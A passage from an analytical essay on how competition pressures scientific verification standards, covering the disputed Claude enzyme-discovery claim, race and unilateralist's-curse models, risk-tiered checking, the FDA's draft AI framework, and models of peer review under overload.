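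Biologists objected more to the word "discovery" than to the data. Lucas Harrington wrote in a post that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. James O'Donnell's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026), in MIT Technology Review, reports that Eli Lilly's chief executive endorsed the post. A digest of that article, *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), adds that Harrington wanted AI companies to set a high standard now, so that people will recognise a fundamental discovery when one comes. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results preliminary. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

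Others questioned whether the finding was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than one, but had not published. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had also been sharing their research with Claude. Anthropic said that it knew of no earlier publication, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove any connection. Outsiders can't yet compare the two bodies of work. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said "many of us know about these systems", which suggests that a few calls to specialists would have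 shown that others already knew about them, when a literature search could not.

Nobody has shown that the biological finding is wrong, and publishing a pattern before anyone understands it is normal. Japanese researchers described the CRISPR repeats in 1987, and biologists did not demonstrate their role in bacterial immunity until 2007. Suppressing the pattern until then would have helped nobody. The claim about Claude's independence, however, went beyond the evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) compares two Anthropic documents. The announcement limits the scientists' part to the initial prompt and the laboratory work, while the technical report describes a later phase in which "the authors directed the analysis".

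Anthropic had tested an earlier result more fully. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes how two outside firms made and tested small proteins that Claude had designed to bind particular targets. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* gives success rates from 90% on some targets to 0% on others, so the company published failures too. A binding test takes weeks and has a clear answer, whereas finding the purpose of an unknown viral system could take years. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) draws a similar contrast between mathematics and biomedicine. An AI laboratory's rating for how soon errors show should therefore be 0 for a proof in Lean and 2 for a claim about what a gene does. The table uses 1 as an average.

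### Actors that gain less from speed

Militaries can approve a treatment for their own use, keep the results secret and order people to take it. In June 2020 China's Central Military Commission approved a COVID-19 vaccine for its forces before the large trial that would show whether it worked. During the Gulf War the FDA let the US military give troops two unapproved products without their consent. Congress later allowed only the president to waive consent. Both cases happened in an emergency, which fits the prediction that a military's score depends mostly on how much it needs speed.

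An established drug developer loses sales for every month of delay, but regulators, courts and doctors can penalize it for an error. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and in 2007 agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits. But Vioxx had been on sale for five years by the time it was withdrawn, so even the threat of penalties did not lead to the harm being found early.

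Universities, like AI laboratories, sometimes relax their standards under competitive pressure. On March 23, 1989, the University of Utah held a press conference to announce that two chemists had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. A group at nearby Brigham Young University was doing related work, and the two groups had planned to submit papers together the next day. Within weeks, other laboratories had tried and failed to reproduce the result. Exaggerated press releases are a less dramatic but more common lapse. Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers behind them, and found that a third made stronger claims about cause and effect than the paper did. The exaggerated releases got little or no extra news coverage, so universities may be giving up accuracy without gaining publicity.

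Large national regulators can't move elsewhere, and their staff usually get more blame for a harmful drug than for a late one. A government that wants prestige can change that incentive. Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, after tests on 76 people. The large trial later reported 91.6% efficacy, so the government was right about the vaccine even though it had accepted too little evidence. A defender of standards who predicts disaster every time somebody skips a check will often be wrong, as they would have been about Sputnik V.

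Conferences and preprint servers rank last because extra papers bring them more work than income. STOC and arXiv both responded to the surge in submissions by placing limits on authors. But the five questions measure only the reasons for relaxing standards deliberately. An overloaded conference can score 4 and still check papers less well each year because its reviewers have less time for each one.

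### What would overturn the ranking

Repeating Bohannon's experiment with a comparison group of journals that charge readers would test the ranking of author-paid journals. If both kinds accepted the same flawed papers equally often, the author fee would not matter much and they should have the same rating. Permissive jurisdictions should rank lower if they required clinics to publish every patient's outcome, because errors would then show sooner. For AI laboratories, the most informative event would be a company holding back a major result for outside review while a known rival was close to announcing. If that happened several times at more than one company, a gain rating of 2 would be hard to defend.

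Regulators could move up the ranking. If companies could sell in most rich countries with a foreign approval, the FDA would have to compete for applications, and its score would double to 10. A regulator's budget and the share of companies that apply elsewhere first are worth watching because both would change before any standard did.

### The unilateralist's curse

Errors of judgement, as well as incentives, can lead somebody to move first. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains how. Suppose that several actors all want what is best for everyone, any of them can take a step alone, and each acts if it judges the step worthwhile. If their judgements contain random errors, the step happens as soon as the most optimistic actor favours it, even if the average judgement is that it would do harm. In one of the paper's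 examples, a group of scientists has accidentally made a dangerous virus. Most think that publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

The same reasoning applies to accepting findings. If each of *n* actors has an independent chance *p* of wrongly accepting a finding, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 5%, the chance that at least one actor errs is 23% for five actors and 92% for 50. Keeping that chance at 5% with 50 actors would require each to have an error rate of about 0.1%. The same arithmetic helps an author who submits a flawed paper to one journal after another. If each journal misses the flaw one time in ten, five attempts give a 41% chance of acceptance.

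The number of actors can therefore matter more than how careful each one is. Suppose each of five AI laboratories has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting a finding, and each of 200 universities has a 0.5% chance. The probability that at least one laboratory will do so is 41%, compared with 63% for at least one university. The ranking compares how likely a single actor of each kind is to relax its standards, so predicting where the first case will come from also requires counting the actors of each kind.

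Independence is a strong assumption. If all 50 actors check a finding with the same AI model, they may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, the chance of a wrong acceptance stays at 5%, but when one happens, all 50 actors accept the finding and none of them objects.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that an actor give weight to what others in its position have decided. A laboratory that is about to announce something could ask why nobody else has. If ten competent groups saw the same evidence and held back, the laboratory has a reason to doubt its own judgement. If they haven't looked, their silence isn't evidence either way. The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block a step. If each of five reviewers has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound finding and a single rejection is final, 23% of sound findings are rejected. Making a requirement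 stricter by giving more people a veto therefore causes more sound findings to be rejected.

### Leaders and laggards

Predictions tend to differ on whether a competitor that is behind or one that is ahead will relax standards first. A laggard will probably lose even if it keeps every check, so it has less to lose by skipping some. A leader can produce results faster than anyone can check them, and may think its record justifies less checking.

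The race model by Armstrong and colleagues supports both predictions, depending on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of

*S* = *x* / (1 + *E*(*n* − 1)),

up to full safety at 1. With two teams and *E* = 1, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, and one with a capability of 1.5 chooses 0.75. The laggard takes more risk but still loses, so only the leader's risk has any effect. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *E*. A leader that is 0.2 ahead keeps a safety level of only 0.2, while one that is a full point ahead takes no risk at all.

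Evidence from outside science is mixed. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) found that mutual fund managers who were behind at midyear increased their funds' risk more than those who were ahead. Busse (2001) repeated the analysis with daily instead of monthly data, and the effect disappeared.

The mathematical announcements of 2026 fit the prediction about leaders somewhat better. Both sides relaxed their standards in some way during the Navier–Stokes race, but a month later, when no rival was known to be close, OpenAI published hundreds of manuscripts, most without a complete Lean proof, because it had more results than it could check. Most likely, laggards cut corners when a single result decides the race, and leaders do so when they produce results in bulk. Editors should therefore look hardest at claims about famous open problems from teams that have just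 heard a rumour about a rival, and at ordinary submissions from whoever sends the most.

### Actors with a reputation to lose

Some actors keep to a standard even under strong pressure to relax it. In September 2020, with a US election approaching and President Trump promising a vaccine soon, the chief executives of nine drug companies pledged not to seek approval for a COVID-19 vaccine until a large trial had shown that it was safe and effective. The signatories included the companies leading the race, which had the most to gain from an early approval. But the larger companies, such as Pfizer and Merck, sell many other products to the same doctors, and a failed vaccine could have damaged trust in all of those products. This doesn't explain why Moderna signed, since it had nothing on the market yet. The pledge also put the signatories at little disadvantage to their rivals, because most of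 the leading Western developers signed it.

A strong reputation can also reduce the loss from coming second, as it did for well-known teams in the Protein Data Bank study. A famous laboratory therefore risks less by taking the time to finish its checks.

But a good reputation does not always make an institution careful. On May 22, 2020, *The Lancet*, a highly respected medical journal, published a study that linked hydroxychloroquine to deaths among COVID-19 patients. The data supposedly came from 671 hospitals. Outside researchers found implausible numbers, the company that held the data refused to release them for an audit, and three of the paper's authors retracted it on June 4. By then the World Health Organization had paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of a trial. *The Lancet* had not checked the data before publication, and its reputation probably led more people to believe the paper.

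Reputation protects a standard best when outsiders can detect an error quickly, trace it to whoever made it and take their business elsewhere. Drug companies in a public vaccine race met all three conditions. An AI laboratory that announces a proof meets the first two, but a laboratory that announces an enzyme of unknown function may not learn for years whether it was right on the points that matter.

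## Matching the amount of checking to the risk

An editor who demands a full check of every paper delays hundreds of authors whose mistakes would hurt nobody, which gives them a reason to prefer a laxer journal. Editors can avoid some of this pressure by sorting findings into risk tiers. Findings in the same tier must pass the same amount of checking because errors in them would do similar harm.

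### Building the tiers

The tier depends on how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how far the decision rests on the AI output alone. A wrong prediction about which of 200 compounds to test first delays a laboratory by a few weeks, because the tests expose the mistake. A wrong prediction of a safe dose could kill somebody if doctors had no other evidence.

If people can undo the harm a wrong finding would cause, an institution can release the finding early and correct it later. If they can't, the check has to come before anyone uses the finding. A simple scheme for a research hospital might look like this.

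| AI output | If it is wrong | Can people undo the harm? | Reliance on the AI output | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of compounds to test | Wasted laboratory time | Yes | Low, since the laboratory tests them anyway | None |
| Literature review that guides five years of grants | Misspent money | Partly | High | Specialists trace a sample of claims to their sources |
| Analysis behind a change in routine care | Worse treatment for many patients | Partly | Medium, if earlier trials agree | A second team repeats the analysis from the raw data |
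| Starting dose for a first human trial | Injury or death | No | High, unless laboratory and animal data agree | Independent analysis, plus laboratory and animal tests |

The check also has to be able to find the error. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, ranks checks by soundness, meaning whether a claim that passes must be true, and by how hard it is for an AI agent to pass without establishing that its claim is true. It ranks formal proof checkers highest and a language model judging its own output lowest. Most research by AI agents is in fields where only the weaker checks exist. Certainty isn't possible in those fields, but the top tier can still require several checks that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

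### A worked example

In this invented example, an institution receives 1,000 findings, of which 10% are wrong. An error would cost 1 unit in each of 900 findings, 20 units in each of another 90, and 1,000 units in each of the last ten. A light check costs 1 unit per finding and catches 40% of errors, while a full check costs 10 units and catches 90%.

| Plan | Cost of checking | Expected loss from remaining errors |
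|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 1,270 |
| Light checks for all 1,000 | 1,000 | 762 |
| Full checks for the top 100 | 1,000 | 208 |
| Full checks for the top ten only | 100 | 370 |

Without checks, the ten gravest findings account for 1,000 of the expected loss of 1,270. Light checks for everything leave 60% of the total, or 762. Full checks for the top 100 leave a tenth of the loss from those findings, which is 118, and all 90 of the loss from the rest, for a total of 208. Full checks for the top 100 therefore cost the same as light checks for everything but leave little more than a quarter as much loss.

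The last row shows that the institution might do better still by checking less. If *w* and *m* are again the shares of wrong findings and of missed errors, *H* is the harm from an error and *k* is the cost of the check, the check pays for itself when

*w*(1 − *m*)*H* > *k*.

With these numbers, a light check is worthwhile when an error would cause a loss of more than 25, and a full check is better than a light one when the loss would exceed 180. For the 90 middling findings, the loss from an error is below both thresholds. Requiring full checks on them would cost 900 and prevent a loss of only 162, so a critic would be right to call the requirement wasteful.

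All of this assumes that the institution sorted the findings correctly. If it files five of the ten most serious findings as low risk, nobody checks them, and the expected loss under the plan for the top 100 rises from 208 to 658, or 90 for each misfiled finding. Tiered checking still has a lower expected loss than light checks for everything until the seventh mistake, which raises the loss to 838.

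Misfiling also weakens the argument for checking only the top ten. A grave finding filed one tier too low gets no check under that plan, but still gets a full one under the plan for the top 100. Part of the money spent on the middle tier therefore insures against sorting errors.

### The FDA's framework for AI evidence

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out a tiered scheme for companies that use an AI model to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It has seven steps:

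1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the model's "context of use", meaning its exact role and what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Rate the risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for that use.

The rating in step 3 combines model influence and decision consequence. Influence is how much the model's output counts relative to other evidence. Consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be, taking account of its probability. Reversibility has no separate rating and counts only toward the seriousness of the outcome.

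One of the two worked cases concerns a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict who is at low risk, based on laboratory values and other baseline characteristics, and send those people home. Influence is high because the decision rests on the model alone, and consequence is high because a participant sent home could have the reaction far from a hospital, so the overall risk is high.

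In the other case, a manufacturer uses AI to check from images whether every vial of an injectable drug holds the right volume. Consequence is again high, because a wrong volume could lead to dosing errors. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from each batch, so the FDA rates influence as low and the overall risk as medium. Those ratings are lenient for some errors. If one vial in 100 is underfilled and the manufacturer measures 20, the sample has only an 18% chance of including a bad one. Sampling works well for faults that affect the whole batch, but the AI is still almost the only safeguard against scattered ones.

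The agency wants more evidence when the rating is higher. For some low-risk models it may ask for very little. For high-risk ones it may ask how the company collected the training data, how it kept the test data separate, and how uncertain the model's predictions are. If a person works alongside the model, the company should test how well the two perform together. Otherwise, a company could claim low influence by adding a reviewer who approves whatever the model suggests.

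A company that falls short at step 7 can lower the model's influence by adding other kinds of evidence. It can't lower the consequence rating this way, because that rating doesn't depend on how the company uses the model. An applicant therefore has to supply evidence to move down a tier, which is a good feature for any tier scheme.

Nearly two years later, the framework is still a draft and is not binding. FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* lists no final version among the 2026 drug guidances up to October 20, although a related international guideline on model-informed drug development became final in June. The agency has many cases to learn from, since FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* counts more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, and RAPS later reported more than 800. In January 2026, the FDA and its European counterpart published ten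 shared principles for using AI in drug development.

More guidance is coming, but slowly. *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA's main drug centre plans a supplement on assuring the quality of AI-based systems in manufacturing and clinical research. Tala Fakhouri, who worked on AI policy at the FDA and now advises drug companies at the contract research firm Parexel, told PharmaVoice that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year. In November the FDA named a regulatory framework for AI, which federal agencies now call "super intelligence", as a key priority (FDA, 2026).

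The framework's scope can matter as much as its ratings. It leaves out AI used in drug discovery and in internal work that doesn't affect patients or the reliability of studies. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade group, asked the agency to define "model", according to RAPS. A narrow definition would exempt some software from the tiers without anyone having to argue that it was low risk.

### Risk-based animal testing

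Under TrialBlazer, the plan to speed up early drug research in the United States, the FDA is also introducing tiers for the animal tests that come before a first human trial. Companies have historically tested most small-molecule drugs in two species. According to the HHS roadmap, the agency will consider "population risk", which depends on who takes the first doses, and "pharmaceutical risk", which depends on how well scientists understand the drug's target and type.

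A familiar kind of drug for people with a life-threatening disease might need testing in only one animal species, or none if existing human data are enough to judge its safety. A drug with a novel target that will be given to healthy volunteers would presumably need the most testing. HHS describes only the ends of each scale, so reviewers will have to decide how much testing to require for a novel drug for dying patients.

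Population risk combines the harm a drug could do with the case for giving it sooner, and a designer should consider these separately. A toxic dose harms a patient at least as badly as a healthy volunteer. The harm of waiting and the chance that the drug might help can justify a lower tier of testing for the patient, but they don't make an animal test any less informative.

HHS notes that developing one antibody can use hundreds of animals, and that for some classes of drug, animal studies are known not to produce useful information. Dropping those studies removes delay without losing useful evidence. It also matters which tests a tier requires, as a 2006 drug trial in London showed. Six healthy men suffered organ failure after their first dose of TGN1412, an antibody that activated immune cells in a new way, although monkeys had tolerated doses about 500 times as high. A regulator would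 have been right to put TGN1412 in the top tier, but more tests in monkeys would probably not have revealed the danger, while tests on suitable human cells might have.

The FDA is also exploring a "weight of evidence" approach, in which reviewers judge all the existing laboratory and clinical data together instead of requiring a fixed list of studies. This avoids pointless tests, but two reviewers could read the same file and ask for different amounts of evidence. The agency published draft guidance on antibodies in December 2025, on alternatives to animal tests in March 2026 and on certain cancer drugs in May. Companies can plan more easily with specific drafts like these than with a general promise to consider risk.

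### Triage and verification cascades

ArXiv now receives 40,000 papers a month, too many to discuss individually in the way a regulator can discuss each drug with its developer. *The Verification Bottleneck*, an ICLR 2026 paper, proposes "epistemic triage" to decide what people should check first. This triage would combine statistical thresholds, software that looks for anomalies, and prediction markets where people bet on whether a result will hold up. "Verification cascades" would then give each finding a status based on how deeply people had checked it. AI-generated claims would start as provisional and change status only under stated conditions.

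Zong and Zhang (2026) develop a similar idea in more detail in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*. Their ladder of checks has eight levels. The lowest records that a paper is relevant, and the highest that someone has successfully used its result. Each level supports only a limited claim. Someone who has run the released code can say that it produces the reported outputs, but only a test with new, independently produced data counts as a replication. Such labels on Anthropic's enzyme announcement would have separated what the company's scientists had tested from what they had not, without delaying the announcement.

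Zong and Zhang choose the next check using a score that multiplies six quantities and divides the product by the expected cost. The quantities are the checker's competence for the task, the claim's uncertainty, the consequences of its being right or wrong, how neglected the claim is, the checker's independence, and how much the check would add. They offer the score as a starting point for pilots, which would have to show that people can estimate these quantities at all.

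The worked example shows why the score should count what a check adds to earlier ones. Suppose a light check is the first tenth of a full check. On one of the most serious findings, the light check prevents a loss of 40 for each unit spent. Completing the full check prevents a further 5.6 per unit, which is still seven times as much as a first light check on a middling finding. An institution that gave every finding a first check before giving any a second would check the middling findings first, even though completing the full check on the most serious one prevents more loss per unit.

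*Epistemic Throughput* (2026) treats triage as a mathematical problem. An institution runs a low-effort but unreliable screen on all the candidates, then uses a limited number of accurate checks on some of them. The goal is to learn as much as possible about which claims are true. An institution that followed this model literally could use its accurate checks on uncertain but harmless claims, so anyone using it to set tiers of checking would need to weight each claim by the harm an error would cause.

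Screens also miss errors. *The Verification Bottleneck* puts the share of manuscript errors that AI detects at 21%. Newer models probably do better, but a screen anywhere near that level can only help decide which papers to review first, because it misses too many errors for any paper to safely skip review.

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a more cautious filter for mathematics. One stage proposes errors in a solution and another checks whether they are real, so that the filter rejects many invalid solutions and very few valid ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions are valid, and the filter rejects 70% of the invalid ones and 2% of the valid ones. Experts would then read 368 solutions instead of 1,000, and two valid ones would be lost. Experts would still read the 270 remaining invalid solutions, though some might fool them. A filter that excused low-risk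 drug data from review should err toward sending too much data to review rather than too little, because nobody would read what it excused.

### Who should assign the tier

The author or company knows the most about a finding, so they should describe it and its likely uses. Somebody else should choose its tier, because the author or company gains the most from a low one. The FDA draft expects companies to discuss the risk rating with the agency early on. At a journal, an editor could choose the tier after asking people who would rely on the result, such as doctors or another laboratory, since they would bear much of the harm if it were wrong. A finding whose uses nobody can describe should start in a high tier.

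It also helps if two people rate a finding before they see the tier its author proposed. Zong and Zhang recommend a similar precaution for reviews, because experiments in other settings have found that people change their judgements when they can see other people's. In the worked example, the lowest tier contains 905 findings, five of them grave. A second rating that caught all five would prevent a loss of 450, so each rating would be worth up to about half the price of a light check. An institution can also audit a sample of its tier assignments later.

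### How tiers drift

Suppose raters place ten findings in too high a tier and ten in too low a tier each year. Authors whose findings were placed too high appeal, and eight of them win. Nobody appeals against a tier that is too low. That leaves two findings too high and ten too low, even though the raters were unbiased. Next year's applicants then cite the successful appeals as precedents.

Competition speeds up this drift. If two journals publish identical risk tiers, the one that puts borderline papers in lower tiers will answer authors sooner. It can still truthfully say that it requires the same checks as its rival for high-risk work.

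Medical devices can receive much less checking than their risk class calls for. US law put metal-on-metal hip implants in the highest of three risk classes, but until 2016 a transitional rule let companies sell them by showing that they were substantially equivalent to an earlier device. The FDA cleared one such hip, DePuy's ASR, without a clinical trial. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced its ancestry through dozens of earlier devices. Each step in such a chain can look small, although the last device may differ greatly from the first. DePuy recalled the ASR in 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one.

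Companies can also check work more heavily than its risk warrants. In *A former AI regulator, now in industry* (Trang, 2026), Fakhouri complains that companies read the FDA's flexible guidance as conservatively as possible because they fear inspections. When a company wants to use Claude to translate code from one programming language to another, its lawyers may tell it to follow guidance from 2002. Under that approach, companies took screenshots of every click to prove that a program worked the same way every time, which makes little sense for a system whose answers vary. Fakhouri also sees companies monitor trivial data, such as patients' addresses, as closely as the measurements used to decide whether a drug works.

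Fakhouri partly blames the FDA, where inspectors don't always follow the policies that other staff write and job cuts have removed experienced people. As a consultant, Fakhouri has a stake in the subject, but the complaint fits the incentives, since a company that fears blame more than delay will check too much. Authors who can go to another journal have the opposite incentive and will push for less checking. Fakhouri's remedy is more published examples of what the agency expects, which would help with both problems because people could compare a new case with a settled one.

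### Early findings that others build on

A finding's tier usually reflects its first use, and the first use of basic research rarely endangers anyone. In 2006 *Nature* published a study that linked a protein cluster to memory loss in mice bred to model Alzheimer's disease. Judged by its immediate effect on patients, it would have belonged in a low tier. Other papers had cited it more than 2,000 times by 2024, when most of its authors agreed to retract it because of manipulated images. Researchers disagree about how far it misled the field, but an error in it could clearly do more harm in 2024 than in 2006.

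The thresholds in the worked example can show when such a finding needs another check. If an error would cause a loss of 1 unit for each project that relies on the result, a light check becomes worthwhile after 25 projects and a full check after 180. No single project may have a reason to do either check itself. An AI system that can start 200 follow-up projects in a week could pass both thresholds before a referee starts reading the paper. Zong and Zhang use the term "verification debt" for the unresolved claims that accumulate when new work arrives faster than people can check it.

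Drug discovery has the same problem in a milder form. The FDA's framework can reasonably leave discovery out, because a trial will test whether the drug works. But if an AI system picks the wrong biological target and ten companies build on it, their trials will expose the error only after the companies have spent years and a lot of money and patients have taken drugs that could not help them.

An institution can assign a tier to each use of a finding instead of to the finding itself. A result could appear quickly with a provisional label, and a stricter check would be required when somebody wanted to base a human trial on it or when the number of dependent projects passed a threshold. The FDA's framework already treats AI models this way, since a company must rate the same model again for each new question. Somebody would have to track which projects depend on which findings, and ordinary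 citations are a poor guide because authors also cite work they don't rely on.

### Whether tiers defend a standard or dissolve it

Tiers of checking make a requirement easier to defend because fewer people have reason to object. In the worked example, 900 of the 1,000 authors face no delay. The institution can explain to each of the other 100 what harm it is trying to prevent, which is harder when ranking compounds requires the same check as choosing a dose. Tiers also free reviewers for the highest-risk findings, so those checks can be faster.

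But tiers also let an institution relax a standard without changing any rule. A journal could move a fifth of its papers into a tier without review, and only people who read the assignments would know. An institution can also shift the burden of argument onto its own reviewers, as the FDA's default of requiring one trial may do.

Calling a rule "risk-based" can obscure the fact that it requires less evidence. In *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation*, for example, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology argues partly from competition with China and urges Congress to require the FDA to take a risk-based approach to clinical holds, which are orders that stop or delay a trial. The FDA could then place a hold on a first human trial only if it had identified credible safety concerns. Existing rules also allow a hold when an application contains too little information to judge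 the risk. If Congress removed that ground, a company with missing data could be less likely to face a hold than one whose data raised concerns.

Tiers of checking are most useful where errors differ greatly in harm, where people can foresee most of that difference, and where moving down a tier requires new evidence. Drug safety meets these conditions fairly well. In basic research, the harm from errors is often hard to foresee, so a result's tier needs to change with how the result is used. In both fields, an institution can make the top tier harder to weaken by defining it as a list of uses instead of a score. An applicant can argue for months about whether a risk is medium or high, but has little room to dispute whether a healthy volunteer will take the first dose.

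## Making checks faster so that skipping them gains less

Sorting findings by risk spares most authors a long wait, but the few with findings in the top tier still face one, and some of them will be racing a rival. An institution that wants to keep requiring checks on those findings can try to make the checks faster.

The rule for deciding whether to release a result unchecked suggests why the time checks take is often the easiest thing to change. The timing of a competing result depends on the rival, the credit for coming second depends on the whole field, and the penalty for an error depends on readers, employers and courts. But a journal or laboratory decides how to carry out its own checks, so it can often shorten them without anyone else's agreement.

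The rule also gives a target. If the expected penalty is smaller than what the laboratory would lose by coming second, checking pays as long as

*t* < −ln(1 − *pdL*/*sV*) / *λ*.

In the earlier example where the winner takes all the credit, the limit was about 18 days, or 36% of the 50 days a rival took on average to arrive. If AI makes rivals ten times as fast, the limit falls to 1.8 days. OpenAI's 17-hour formalization in Lean would still fit within that limit, but a check that AI had cut from 30 days to three would not.

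A fast check is not efficient if it finds little. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) defines the effective cost of a check as *c*/*κ*, where *c* is the cost of doing the check and *κ*, between 0 and 1, is how decisive its evidence is. A one-hour check with a *κ* of 0.05 has the same effective cost as a 20-hour check that settles the question (*κ* = 1).

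### How far AI can shorten different checks

| What people are checking | What AI can speed up | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Writing the formal proof, looking for counterexamples | Comparing the formal statement with the intended theorem |
| Code and statistics | Rerunning the analysis, reading the code, trying other assumptions | Getting the data, judging whether the analysis suits the question |
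| Claims about the literature | Finding each cited paper and comparing it with the claim | Weighing papers that disagree |
| Laboratory work | Choosing the most informative experiment, analysing the results | Growing cells or animals, repeating the experiment elsewhere |
| Clinical outcomes | Recruiting patients, preparing and analysing data | Waiting for patients to recover, relapse or die |

Mathematicians can already use AI to check batches of old papers. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers over several months. The AI flagged mistakes in five papers, including one of Castillo-Ramirez's own, and the mistakes in all five were real. Nobody knows how many mistakes it missed in the other papers.

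Rerunning code is the quickest way to check it, but this can miss errors because wrong code gives the same wrong answer every time. Torres (2026), in the newsletter *No. 034*, describes a World Bank team's audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science. The team reproduced the results of 85% of the articles but found substantive coding errors in 26 of the 110. Even if every article that failed to reproduce had such an error, so did at least nine that reproduced. The team has since released instructions for an AI agent that reads the code, runs through more than 60 checks and ranks the problems it finds by severity.

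A fast audit can be impossible to check. Kelkar (2026), in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI*, recounts how an anonymous author had AI agents reanalyse papers by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, then published a list of problems without data or code. Readers could not tell whether the agents or the economists had made the mistakes.

A company can't use AI to skip the follow-up in a cancer trial. It could finish the trial sooner by measuring whether tumours shrink instead of whether patients live longer, but that lowers *κ* and may not reduce the effective cost.

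### What happens when reviewers judge by appearance

You and colleagues also model what happens to a journal or conference that can't check everything. Each paper has a true scientific value, *T*. Reviewers check a share *q* of papers properly and score them at *T*. They judge the rest by appearance, which adds an error, Δ, that averages zero. The model calls the correlation between scores and true value "truth-coupling", and derives it as

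*ρ* = 1 / √(1 + (1 − *q*)²*r*),

where *r* is the variance of Δ divided by the variance of *T*. The share that reviewers can check is 1/Λ, or all papers if Λ is below 1. Λ is "verification pressure": the number of claims multiplied by the effective cost of checking each one, divided by the reviewers' capacity.

Authors respond to this. Each devotes a share *e* of their effort to making the work sound and the rest to making it look good, and receives

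*f*(*e*) + (1 − *q*)*γ*(1 − *e*).

Here *f* is the reward for sound work, which rises more slowly as effort increases, and *γ* is the rate at which appearance is rewarded when nobody checks. Authors put no effort into soundness when (1 − *q*)*γ* is at least *f*′(0), the reward for the first bit of careful work.

The table shows the results of both formulas for invented values, with *r* = 1, *γ* = 2 and the marginal reward for sound work equal to 1 − *e*.

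| Verification pressure | Share of papers checked | Truth-coupling | Effort on soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 1.33 | 75% | 0.97 | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.89 | 0% |

When submissions double, the scores still track true value closely, but authors have stopped trying to be right. An editor who looked only at how past decisions turned out would notice too late. Halving the effective time per check would bring the pressure back to 1 and restore authors' incentive to be right.

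The coupling formula is somewhat optimistic. It blends a check and a guess within each paper's score, although reviewers in the model check some papers and guess about others. In that case the formula should have no square, and coupling in the last row would be 0.82. The model also assumes that a proper check is never wrong, and You and colleagues did not fit it to data from any journal.

They conclude that AI should produce evidence that reviewers can inspect, for instance by rerunning an experiment with different random seeds or searching for counterexamples. A tool that predicts the score a human reviewer would give adds no checking capacity, and it makes it easier to optimise how a paper looks. They answer the objection that human scores are the best labels available by pointing out that overloaded reviewers produced those scores. They reply to people who want no AI in review that the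 number of submissions will keep growing while human capacity does not. That reply is persuasive only if AI can check well.

### A game between authors and reviewers

In You and colleagues' model, the share of papers checked depends only on capacity. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also lets reviewers choose between assessing papers carefully and relying on superficial signs of merit. Authors choose between exploratory research and work aimed mainly at acceptance. People and AI systems can follow any of these strategies, and each strategy spreads when it brings greater rewards than the alternative.

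In the main example, an accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. The effort of producing a paper subtracts 0.2 if the work is exploratory and 0.1 if it is acceptance-oriented. Careful reviewers accept 65% of exploratory papers and 45% of acceptance-oriented ones, while superficial reviewers do the reverse. If all reviewers are careful, exploratory work therefore earns an average of 0.45 and acceptance-oriented work 0.35. If all are superficial, exploratory work earns 0.25 and acceptance-oriented work 0.55. Authors switch to acceptance-oriented work once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial. This threshold is below half because acceptance-oriented work takes less effort.

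Reviewers weigh the time they save by skimming against what they gain from accuracy. Acceptance-oriented authors add to the workload, which makes skimming more attractive. In the example, reviewers prefer to skim once more than half of authors are acceptance-oriented. The field then settles into one of two stable states, depending on where it starts. In one, authors explore and reviewers read carefully. In the other, authors don't explore, reviewers skim, and nobody gains by changing alone.

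Both states publish the same number of papers. If an acceptance-oriented paper has 60% of the scientific value of an exploratory one, the second state produces 40% less value, but publication counts don't show the loss. The 60% figure is an assumption, and when Liu and colleagues used 120% instead, the second state was better.

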